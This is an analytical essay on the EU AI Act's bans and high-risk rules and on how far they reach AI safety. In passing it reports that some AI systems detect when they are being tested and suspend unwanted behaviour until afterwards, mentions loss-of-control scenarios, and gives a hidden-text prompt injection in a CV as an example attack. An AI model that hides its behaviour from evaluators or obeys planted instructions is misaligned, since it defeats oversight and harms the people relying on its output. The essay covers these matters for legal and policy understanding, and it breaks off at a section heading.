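# The EU AI Act's Bans and High-Risk Rules: What They Address and Where They Fall Short of AI Safety

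## How the Act sorts AI by use, and what AI safety asks

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, governs the sale and use of artificial intelligence in the European Union. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and sets detailed duties for a longer list of "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit. As a regulation, it binds companies in all 27 member states directly, and it also binds foreign companies that offer AI systems in the EU. The Act defines an AI system as software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

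The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, gives two motives for it. Existing law left gaps where AI could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, especially privacy and equal treatment. The Union also feared that member states would fill those gaps with their own rules and so split the single market.

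Smuha describes the Act as essentially product-safety legislation. European product-safety law sets out what a toy, lift or medical device must achieve, and standards bodies write the technical details. Once a manufacturer shows that its product conforms, it can be sold freely across the EU, while national authorities police the market. The legislature applied this scheme to software that ranks job applicants or predicts crimes, and also intended the scheme to protect fundamental rights.

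Scholars disagree with the legislature about how well the two tasks fit together. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the Act as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights law that can fail if it overlooks the structural differences between them. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, point to one such difference: the Act gives individuals no right of redress, and its institutions monitor products on the market instead of hearing cases about rights. An engineer can find a toaster's faulty wiring on a workbench, but testing a hiring tool's software alone can't show whether the tool treats people unfairly, because that depends on who applies, what the employer does with the scores and what the law counts as discrimination.

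### The tiers

The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The European Commission's *Recital 26* page shows that the legislature committed in the preamble to fitting the rules to the intensity and scope of the risks. In practice, the Act sorts AI systems into four tiers, mostly by what people use them for.

The Act's top tier consists of the practices prohibited by Article 5. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine of them, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The ninth covers AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. This ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

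The next tier is high-risk systems, which are subject to most of the Act's detailed requirements. A system can fall into this tier because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, such as the AI in a surgical robot, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, credit and policing.

Below the high-risk tier, some systems face only transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and AI-generated images must be marked as such. The tiers place no new requirements on other systems. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, puts the vast majority of applications in or near this lowest category and gives spam filters and computer games as examples. Data protection and consumer law still apply to these systems, and every provider and professional user has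 a mild duty to support their staff's understanding of AI.

A large language model fits none of these tiers, because it has no single use. After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the legislature added a separate chapter for such general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Act now regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

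Ebers (2024) argues that the scheme is not truly risk-based because the legislature relied little on empirical evidence, did not weigh risks against benefits and did not provide for case-by-case classification. In Ebers's view, the Act therefore over-regulates some uses and under-regulates others. This criticism is reasonable, since a tool that sorts forty applications for a bakery is in the same high-risk tier as one that filters a million for a multinational, while an unlisted use stays outside the tier however much damage it does. But the list does let companies know in advance which rules apply to them. It is also somewhat flexible, because a provider can claim an exception for a listed system that poses no significant risk, and the Commission can amend Annex III without a full legislative procedure.

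### Provider, deployer and intended purpose

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and a supermarket chain buys it to fill warehouse jobs. Under the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the software company is the provider because it developed the system and placed it on the market under its own name. The supermarket is the deployer because it uses the system in a professional capacity. If the supermarket had commissioned the tool and put it into service under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer. If the tool runs on another firm's language model, that firm is the provider of a general-purpose model, and a separate chapter sets out its duties.

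The job applicants hold neither role. They can complain to an authority if they suspect a breach, as Smuha notes, but the Act's main duties are between companies and regulators.

Which duties apply depends heavily on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of that use. If the provider markets a tool for ranking job applicants, it is a recruitment system and Annex III covers it. If the provider sells the same code as a general document summariser and a recruiter feeds it CVs, the risk to applicants is the same, but the declared purpose is not recruitment. The Act partly addresses this. Its definitions include "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely, and other provisions can shift a provider's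 duties onto whoever repurposes a system. Even so, classification starts from documents that the provider writes.

### When the rules apply

The rules take effect in stages, and in 2026 the legislature moved the later ones through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses by sixteen months, chiefly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed the regulation on 8 July, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

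| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the AI literacy duty and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; deadline for member states to designate authorities and adopt laws on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the bans, the transparency and literacy duties and the rules for general-purpose models |
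| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; end of the extra time for providers of older content generators to mark output as synthetic |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

As of early December 2026, no provider has to meet the high-risk requirements yet, so nobody can observe how they work in practice. Any judgement of them has to rely on experience with similar tools, on comparable laws, and on experiments with single elements such as human oversight.

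Under the European Union's amendment, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are also exempt from them until their design changes significantly. One lawfully sold unit exempts the whole model line. If the CV company makes its first sale in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged tool for years without meeting the requirements, although the bans still apply. The exemption for systems intended for public authorities ends on 2 August 2030.

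### The dangers that the high-risk rules target

In Recital 37 of the same amendment, the legislature briefly explains what the high-risk requirements are for. Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs in a law's preamble, are not binding by themselves. But Kaminski and Selbst stress that the EU's highest court interprets legal text in light of its declared purpose, which gives recitals weight.

The recital lists bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attacks by third parties, and a lack of transparency. The CV tool could have all of these problems. It might mark down women because the company's past hires were mostly men. It might score the same CV differently when the font changes, or misread foreign diplomas. An applicant might hide a line of white text in the file telling the model to rank it first. The recruiter might be unable to see why a candidate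 came last. The Commission's overview page gives this last problem as a main reason for having rules, because it is hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged when nobody can reconstruct the decision.

The requirements follow the list fairly closely. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, inform deployers, make human oversight possible, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

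The recital introduces its list with "including", so the list is open-ended, but all of its examples are product defects. The only example that involves a malicious person is about someone attacking the system, and none covers someone using a system without defects to attack others.

### What AI safety covers

The Act's original 68 definitions include "safety component" but not "safety". The closest thing to an agreed international account of safety is in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. It drew on over 100 experts, some of them nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. The report calls an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction, and sorts the risks into three groups.

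Malicious use covers fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include everyday reliability failures, such as invented facts, flawed code and misleading advice. They also include loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. The last group is wider social harm from very many people and firms adopting capable AI, such as disruption of the labour market or a decline in people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

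Bengio and colleagues call that last group "systemic risks", but the Act uses the term for large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Help with building a pathogen could be a systemic risk under the Act, while Bengio and colleagues classify it as malicious use.

The list in Recital 37 matches the reliability failures well but the other groups poorly. A model that gives a poisoner correct instructions is dangerous because it is accurate. Wider social harm can also come from systems without any defect. If every large employer in a region bought the same well-made CV tool, one low score could shut a person out of all of them, even though no provider had sold a faulty product.

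The safety report also omits some of the Act's concerns. The recital lists bias first, but the report's 2026 edition leaves it out. The 2025 edition covered bias and privacy, whereas the 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left the broader questions to other assessments. A hiring tool that marks people down for their sex is still unsafe by the report's own definition, because it does harm through malfunction.

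### Compliance and safe deployment

A system complies when its provider and deployer have met the legal requirements that apply to them, and its deployment is safe when it does not cause unacceptable harm in its real setting. Compliant systems are often safe, but the Act provides for cases where they are not.

The procedure on the European Commission's *Article 82* page shows that legislators did not expect compliance with the Act to guarantee safety. A national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act for most AI systems, evaluates a high-risk system and consults the body responsible for fundamental rights. If the authority finds that the system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, it must require the company concerned to remove the risk, and it may set a deadline. The company must correct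 every affected system it has made available in the Union, and the Commission then decides whether the national measure was justified.

Part of the gap comes from timing. A provider shows conformity before it sells the system, but any harm happens later and elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in general-purpose AI, meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. They add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous capability.

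Another part comes from what the assessor has to show. Under the Act, a conformity assessment establishes whether a system meets a list of requirements. Safety engineers in some fields work with a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The supermarket's recruiters may be so short of time that they reject everyone ranked below twentieth without reading their applications. A safety case for that warehouse would have to address this habit. A conformity assessment has to consider the tool's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which may well include hasty recruiters in general. But it need not examine how this particular warehouse hires, and the software company may have completed it a year before the supermarket became a customer.

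A provider can also break the law without its product hurting anyone, for example by keeping an incomplete technical file. The paperwork is still useful, because without it an investigator may be unable to find out what went wrong.

### Four questions for each rule

Four questions help to judge how much safety a given rule buys.

Whether the Act's rules cover a harm depends on the AI system's use and declared purpose, so the same injury can be covered in one case and not in another. The high-risk rules cover an applicant whom the CV tool wrongly rejects, at least from December 2027, but mostly do not cover someone whom a fraudster cheats with a cloned voice.

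Some of the Act's rules require a result, while others require only a process. Article 82 requires a result, because the system must no longer present the risk. The AI literacy duty has been almost entirely about process since the 2026 amendment, under which companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. Process rules are easier to follow and to check, but a company can satisfy them in full and achieve little.

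Providers of high-risk systems often carry out the conformity assessment themselves. According to Recital 43 of the amendment, biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the only Annex III systems that outside bodies currently have a role in assessing. The CV company therefore assesses its own tool, and the first independent check may come from a regulator after a complaint.

Authorities cannot always stop harm in time. If an authority orders a correction to the CV tool in March, later applicants benefit, but the people the supermarket turned down in January do not. With some systems, an order cannot prevent even later harm. The Act allows for AI systems to be recalled, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall a model once it has released the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, for anyone to download.

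## The uses that are banned

The legislature banned a few uses of AI outright rather than wait until an authority could order a correction. Article 5 of the Act lists them in ten lettered points. The Commission counts nine bans because it combines the two points that the legislature added in 2026, which cover sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material.

Article 5 bans practices rather than technologies, so the same face-matching program can be lawful when it unlocks a phone and unlawful when police run it on a street camera. All but one of the bans cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, so they apply to both providers and deployers.

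The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the fullest account of how officials read the eight older bans, with examples of lawful and unlawful systems. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They widen the bans by counting any misuse as "use", whether or not anyone could have foreseen it, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech points out. They also apply the bans to general-purpose systems such as chatbots, even though these have no single declared purpose.

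### Manipulation

The first ban protects people's ability to decide for themselves. It applies only when a system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique, the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour or is meant to, and the resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The European Commission also looks for a plausible causal link between these conditions.

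A subliminal technique works outside a person's awareness, for example by flashing an image too briefly for viewers to notice. A purposefully manipulative technique typically exploits cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses. It counts even if the target notices the attempt but cannot resist it. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information that deceives people and changes what they do. The European Commission's examples include a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam.

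No human has to intend the manipulation. A system can pick up manipulative habits from its training data, or because those habits earn good ratings when developers train it on human feedback. The guidelines also describe a system that learns to recognise when it is being tested, suspends its unwanted behaviour and resumes it afterwards, a problem familiar to AI safety researchers. The European Commission classes this as deception and considers that the ban may cover it if significant harm is reasonably likely. Hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, can fall outside the ban, for instance if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive settings such as health care and elections.

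Material distortion means that the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The European Commission borrows from consumer law and asks how an average member of the targeted group would react, but it lets authorities consider a single person where the manipulation is highly personalised. An authority has to prove only that the technique is likely to change behaviour, not that it has already done so. Ordinary persuasion stays lawful. It is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to decide, whereas manipulation is mostly covert.

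The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or accumulates. Self-harm clearly counts as significant, but bruises normally don't.

The European Commission considers a health-coaching chatbot banned if it urges some users to exercise excessively without rest or water, and one of them could well have a heart attack. The provider meant to improve users' health, but it did not take adequate precautions. A therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal cues to help people stop smoking is lawful, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it.

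Companies that offer general chatbots also warn their customers against banned uses. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* tells users not to use the company's services for these purposes, and describes the first banned use as techniques "intended to" distort behaviour. The Act's ban also covers techniques that distort behaviour unintentionally.

### Does the ban reach a persuasive chatbot?

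Two experiments from 2026 let us apply these conditions to real systems. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

The ban does not limit how persuasive a system may be, and a charity that openly deployed such a chatbot would probably not break it. Skillful argument is not a forbidden technique if the arguments are accurate and the listener knows the chatbot's purpose. The donor might well not have given without the chatbot, but that alone does not show that it impaired their ability to make an informed decision. An affordable gift to a genuine charity is also hard to call significant harm. If the charity were a sham and donors lost their savings to it, the same chatbot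 could meet every condition of the ban.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla report an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

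The covert chatbot probably meets the first condition, since its designers built it to steer people without their knowledge. Whether it meets the second is doubtful. A shift of one point is weak evidence that the chatbot appreciably impaired anyone's judgement, although the ban also covers systems intended to cause material distortion, even if they fail. The chatbot most likely falls outside the ban because of the third condition, since a changed opinion on economic policy is not an injury, an illness or a financial loss.

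A one-point shift across millions of voters can decide a close election, and the European Commission treats scale as relevant to whether harm is significant. But it also writes that the effects on individuals should always be material and significant, so it is hard to add up many tiny shifts into one breach. The experiment itself would fall outside the Act if the researchers had developed the chatbot and put it into service solely for science.

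So Article 5 would probably permit a commercial version of either chatbot. The legislature wrote the ban mainly to address hidden influence, but the open conversation moved people far more, at least on this one policy question, and is easier to defend as lawful persuasion. Other rules still apply, including the EU's law on political advertising and, for the most capable models, the duty to assess manipulation as a systemic risk.

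### Exploiting vulnerable people

The second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first, it requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. A breach is easier to prove in one respect, because an authority need not show that the system impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission reasons that people in these groups are already less able to make one.

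For example, an AI toy that rewards children with virtual praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture, is unlawful. A bank may still use a customer's age or economic situation as an input to an AI system if it follows financial and anti-discrimination law and designs the system to protect vulnerable customers.

The ban lists no exceptions, but it covers only certain groups. Extreme poverty counts as a specific situation, and heavy debt or migration status may count too. Loneliness does not count, so an authority acting against a chatbot that exploits a lonely adult would have to use the first ban and meet its extra condition.

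Accidental bias isn't exploitation. If a CV-ranking tool marks down applicants from poor districts because its training data is skewed, its provider does not automatically break this ban. The European Commission takes a stricter view if the provider knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against such a group and that significant harm is likely, but does nothing about it.

### Social scoring

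The third ban is meant to prevent scores that shut people out of society or subject them to constant surveillance. It applies when an AI system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to worse treatment. The ban covers this treatment only if it takes place in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or if it is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

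Most of the European Commission's examples of banned social scoring are more ordinary than a single grade for every citizen, though it includes such a scheme. A welfare agency breaks the ban if it estimates the risk of benefit fraud from a spouse's nationality or from whether the household has an internet connection. In another example, based on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a tax authority sorts parents into categories of suspected fraud using criteria such as low income and dual nationality, then stops their benefits and demands repayment. Private firms can break the ban too, for instance if a life insurer sets premiums using unrelated spending data from a bank.

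Evaluations for a specific, lawful purpose remain legal. A car insurer may raise a driver's premium if a device in the car records speeding, as long as the increase is proportionate to the risk. Lenders may score applicants on income, debts and other relevant financial facts.

Adding a human decision-maker doesn't make a banned score lawful. The European Commission considers the ban to apply if the AI's output plays a sufficiently important role. The Commission also expects providers and deployers to show, when an authority checks, that they used relevant data and that any worse treatment is justified. This helps the people being scored, who usually can't see which data were used.

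### Predicting crime from a profile

The fourth ban applies to systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence solely by profiling that person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The legislature's reason is that people should be judged on what they have done, not on what software predicts from their traits. Examples of such traits in the preamble include nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

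The ban expressly exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, where that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. It also does not cover predictions about companies or about administrative offences, such as minor traffic violations. Nor does it normally apply to a business that profiles customers to protect itself.

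The European Commission's examples of systems likely to be unlawful include a police tool that rates children's risk of future violence or theft partly by the risk levels of their siblings, friends and parents. A map that predicts where burglaries will happen is lawful because it rates places rather than people. If police then use a person's address in a high-crime district to score that person, the system is making an individual prediction and the ban can apply.

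The word "solely" limits the ban, but any extra information must be real, substantial and meaningful, so a police force can't escape it by adding a token fact to a profile. The European Commission still accepts a tool that uses age group, social behaviour, income, employment status and criminal history to help a judge decide on pre-trial detention. The judge is considering an accused person and a specific offence, but the tool compares the accused with other people who share certain traits. A police tool that falls under the express exception counts as high-risk rather than banned, and the requirements for high-risk systems start only in December 2027.

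### Faces, emotions and sensitive traits

The next three bans concern biometric data, meaning data that a computer derives from someone's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or way of typing.

The ban on face scraping is meant to protect people's anonymity. It covers AI tools that create or expand a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet or security cameras. The European Commission gives the example of a company that collects faces from social media so that its customers can upload a photo of a stranger and look for a match. This is unlawful even if people posted the pictures themselves. A crawler that searches only for images of trafficking victims is lawful because its search is targeted. Developers may also collect faces to train a model that generates fictitious people.

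The ban has no express exceptions, but it does not cover voice recordings, or databases that companies completed before February 2025 and have not expanded since. Data protection law applies to both.

The Act bans systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, including during recruitment and admissions, except for medical or safety reasons. The legislature banned this use because it found the science doubtful, given that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and because workers and students are in a weak position to refuse.

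According to the European Commission, the ban on emotion recognition at work stops a call centre from using webcams and voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but not its customers'. A broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile, but inferring that they are happy counts as emotion recognition. The ban does not cover software that judges the mood of a written text, because it does not use biometric data, or software that detects fatigue, because fatigue is a physical state rather than an emotion. The Commission reads the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. An employer may not screen staff for burnout, and "safety" covers life and health but not protection against theft.

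Only the argument from unequal power explains why the ban on emotion recognition is limited to work and education. The scientific doubt applies equally elsewhere, because a system that cannot reliably read a cashier's face cannot reliably read a shopper's either. Outside those two settings, the Act treats emotion recognition as a high-risk use.

The Act bans systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, religion or philosophical convictions, political views, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The ban protects people from unfair treatment based on these inferences. It does not cover labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or certain categorisation in law enforcement.

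The European Commission gives the example of a company that denies someone a service because a system has assigned them to a certain race. An advertising screen that chooses adverts by a viewer's apparent age or gender also categorises people biometrically, but this ban does not cover it because neither trait is on the list.

### Live facial recognition by police

The eighth ban covers police, or someone acting for them, using systems that identify people remotely and in real time in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. Scanning every face in a square can make a whole population feel watched and may deter people from joining a protest. The ban covers only the use of these systems, so a company may still sell them.

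The Act makes three exceptions that let police search live camera feeds. They may look for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may search the feeds to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also look for suspects of certain serious offences, such as murder, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

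Police may use each exception only where national law provides for it. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and obtain prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority. In an urgent case they may start without authorisation, but must request it within 24 hours. They must notify the national regulators of each use.

This ban covers only identification in "real time", which leaves a wide gap. It doesn't apply if police record a demonstration and run the faces through a database the next day, although the Act treats the system as high-risk. The delay may make little difference to a protester who fears being identified by the police.

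### Sexual images made without consent

In the winter of 2025-26, users of the social network X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. The EU was already negotiating the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, and the Commission's proposal had left the bans unchanged. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, several political groups in the Parliament and several governments proposed adding intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material to the bans.

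They succeeded, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The amendment's recitals mention the spread of "nudification" apps, though not Grok by name, and describe non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence and abuse, particularly against women.

One of the two new points covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, unless that person has explicitly consented. It leaves out cartoonish depictions and realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. The second exclusion matters because many of the requests to Grok were for pictures of women in bikinis. The other point covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material. Its exception for lawful work protects police investigators and people who test a system's safeguards by trying to make it produce such material.

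A provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended to generate the forbidden material. A provider also breaks it by offering a system with a legitimate purpose if two conditions are met. The first is that users can get the forbidden output in a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible way, without significant technical modification. The second is that the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that output and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

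If users of a general image editor can repeatedly obtain nude pictures of a colleague by uploading a photo and typing a plain request, the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible. In that case, whether the provider has broken the law depends on its safeguards. The European Union lists possible measures, including removing harmful material from training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users make foreseeable attempts to bypass them.

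The ban is narrower for deployers, who break it only if they use a system in order to make the forbidden material. This includes bypassing the filters of an otherwise lawful system. Accidental output does not count, and a design studio may use a poorly protected editor for ordinary work. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes anyone using AI for purely personal activity. Article 5 therefore does not apply to a teenager who makes nude images of a classmate at home, though it still applies to the provider of the tool. Against the teenager, the victim has to rely on criminal law and other national remedies.

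The ban on intimate images differs from the older bans because the Act itself makes the adequacy of technical safeguards part of the legal test. For manipulation, the European Commission also considers what a provider did to prevent harm when assessing whether harm was reasonably likely, but it does so in non-binding guidelines. The ban on intimate images also has no threshold of significant harm, since the legislature treats creating such material as harmful in itself.

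The new ban therefore comes closer to AI safety than the rest of Article 5. A provider can't avoid it by declaring a harmless purpose, because the ban depends on what people can foreseeably make the system do. But authorities will have to make difficult engineering judgements. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while the recital accepts a sufficient reduction in likelihood, and neither gives a failure rate. On a service that receives a million requests for such images, a filter that blocks 999 in every 1,000 would still let 1,000 images through.

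Models that anyone can download are even harder to correct. The European Union says that corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, including as open source. That is fair to developers, who cannot repair copies on other people's computers, but it means the correction may never reach those copies.

### Disputed limits

Critics of the manipulation ban focus on its requirement of significant harm. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which the European consumer organisation BEUC produced with a law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris, reviews EU law and describes tests of the companion chatbots Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI. It concludes that Article 5 does little about such products, partly because it is unclear which practices the article covers and partly because the harm requirement often excludes psychological harm.

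The European Commission formally disagrees. It explicitly lists psychological harm and gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. But it concedes that such harm can build up slowly and is harder to measure. The critics' strongest argument is therefore that the harm is difficult to prove. An authority would have to show that the app's design, and not something else in the user's life, made serious harm likely, and the evidence may be clear only after the harm has occurred.

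The legislature set a high threshold because it did not want to ban ordinary advertising, which also tries to influence people. Milder manipulation can still be illegal under consumer law, which does not require significant harm. That is reasonable protection for someone whom a chatbot pressures into a subscription, but it does not help when a chatbot covertly changes political opinions, because consumer law protects people only as buyers.

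Civil-society groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now have objected most to the exceptions for police and migration authorities. They wanted a full ban on live facial recognition in public spaces and criticised the legislature for leaving emotion recognition lawful at borders. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security.

Given its aims, the legislature has a fairly strong case for the facial recognition exceptions, because finding an abducted child is urgent and a court or independent authority has to approve the search. But the cameras and software must already be in place when the emergency comes, and police may then find other uses for them. The case for limiting the emotion recognition ban to workplaces and schools is weaker. If unequal power justifies protecting an employee from a machine that supposedly reads feelings, it justifies protecting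 an asylum seeker facing a border guard at least as much.

In its guidelines on social scoring, the European Commission warns that a system that monitors refugee camps to predict who will abscond may be unlawful, but it accepts using data on people's behaviour in the camps to make decisions about resettlement or employment. People who depend on a camp for food and shelter have little chance to refuse that data collection.

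### Enforcement so far

Early in 2026, a year after the first eight bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement or other regulatory action under Article 5. It counts the bans as enforceable from 2 August 2025, but in the Commission's timeline enforcement starts a year later. If enforcement began on the later date, authorities had only four months before December 2026, which is little time to investigate, reach a decision and perhaps impose a fine.

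The lack of cases does not show whether companies are obeying the bans. Some may have quietly withdrawn products, and data protection authorities had already used their own law against some of the same practices. Without decisions, nobody knows how an authority or a court would apply terms such as "significant harm" or "solely".

Responsibility for enforcing the bans is also split among regulators. Ireland's draft law, as the Future of Privacy Forum describes it, divides the bans among existing bodies, including the central bank, the media regulator and the data protection commission. The 2026 amendment gives the European Commission the power to supervise AI systems embedded in very large online platforms. If Grok produced such images on X again, the European Commission would handle the case, while Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission would handle a case against a Dublin supermarket that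 scanned its cashiers' faces for signs of unhappiness.

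## How hiring, credit and other uses are classed as high-risk

Most AI systems that affect someone's job or loan are lawful, but many of them are high-risk, so their providers must meet the Act's detailed requirements. Providers classify their own systems, and can do so by answering five questions:

1. Is it an AI system?
2. Is it a regulated product or a safety component of one?
3. Is its intended use on the list in Annex III?
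4. Does the Article 6(3) exception apply?
5. Was the same type and model on the market before the high-risk rules applied?

The official guidance on high-risk classification appears to be still in draft as of early December 2026. According to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, the Commission released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, after missing a February deadline. The consultation closed on 23 July. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* found no formal timeline for adoption, only a plan to finish before the high-risk rules take effect. Even once adopted, the guidelines will not bind the courts.

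The high-risk rules apply only to AI systems. Software that only follows rules people wrote is not an AI system, because it infers nothing. A bank could therefore decide who gets a loan using a spreadsheet that adds up points for income and years in a job, under rules its staff set by hand, and have no high-risk duties.

### Regulated products and safety components

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as those on lifts and medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also require a conformity assessment by an outside body. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the Commission interprets the assessment condition broadly, which would make more AI systems high-risk than businesses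 may have assumed.

The 2026 amendment narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI used solely for convenience, automation, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety doesn't count. But the European Union kept the rule that a component qualifies, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that shortens the wait for a lift is a safety component if a fault could make the lift move with its doors open, but not if the worst it can do is send the lift to the wrong floor. The change therefore mostly helps providers of features that can fail harmlessly.

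The legislature also excluded products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

The AI Act still determines whether AI in machinery, including many factory robots, is high-risk, but most of its other provisions no longer apply directly to that AI. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. This spares manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. Whether someone working next to a robot arm is equally well protected will depend on how faithfully the Commission carries the requirements over.

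For the other product laws, the Commission can waive individual AI Act requirements where the product law already protects people at least as well. It must specify those cases by August 2027.

### The eight areas of Annex III

Most of the uses that people associate with the Act's high-risk tier are in Annex III, which Article 6(2) makes high-risk.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely; recognising emotions where this is not banned |
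| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| Education | Deciding admissions; marking exams; detecting cheating |
| Employment | Ranking job applicants; monitoring workers |
| Essential services | Scoring credit; deciding on public benefits; pricing life and health insurance; prioritising emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the reliability of evidence or the risk of reoffending |
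| Migration and borders | Helping to examine asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges; influencing elections |

A system used in one of these areas is high-risk only if its intended purpose includes one of the specific uses listed there. For example, the European Commission does not count an accounting firm's use of AI to detect money laundering as law enforcement, because the firm is meeting its own legal duty and not acting on behalf of the police. By contrast, the provider of a chatbot intended to change how people vote would have high-risk duties even if the manipulation ban did not cover the chatbot.

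Adding a human reviewer does not stop a system from being classed as high-risk, because the European Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems. Splitting a tool into harmless-looking modules doesn't avoid this classification either, because the modules count as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. The same applies to AI agents that work together.

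### Hiring and work

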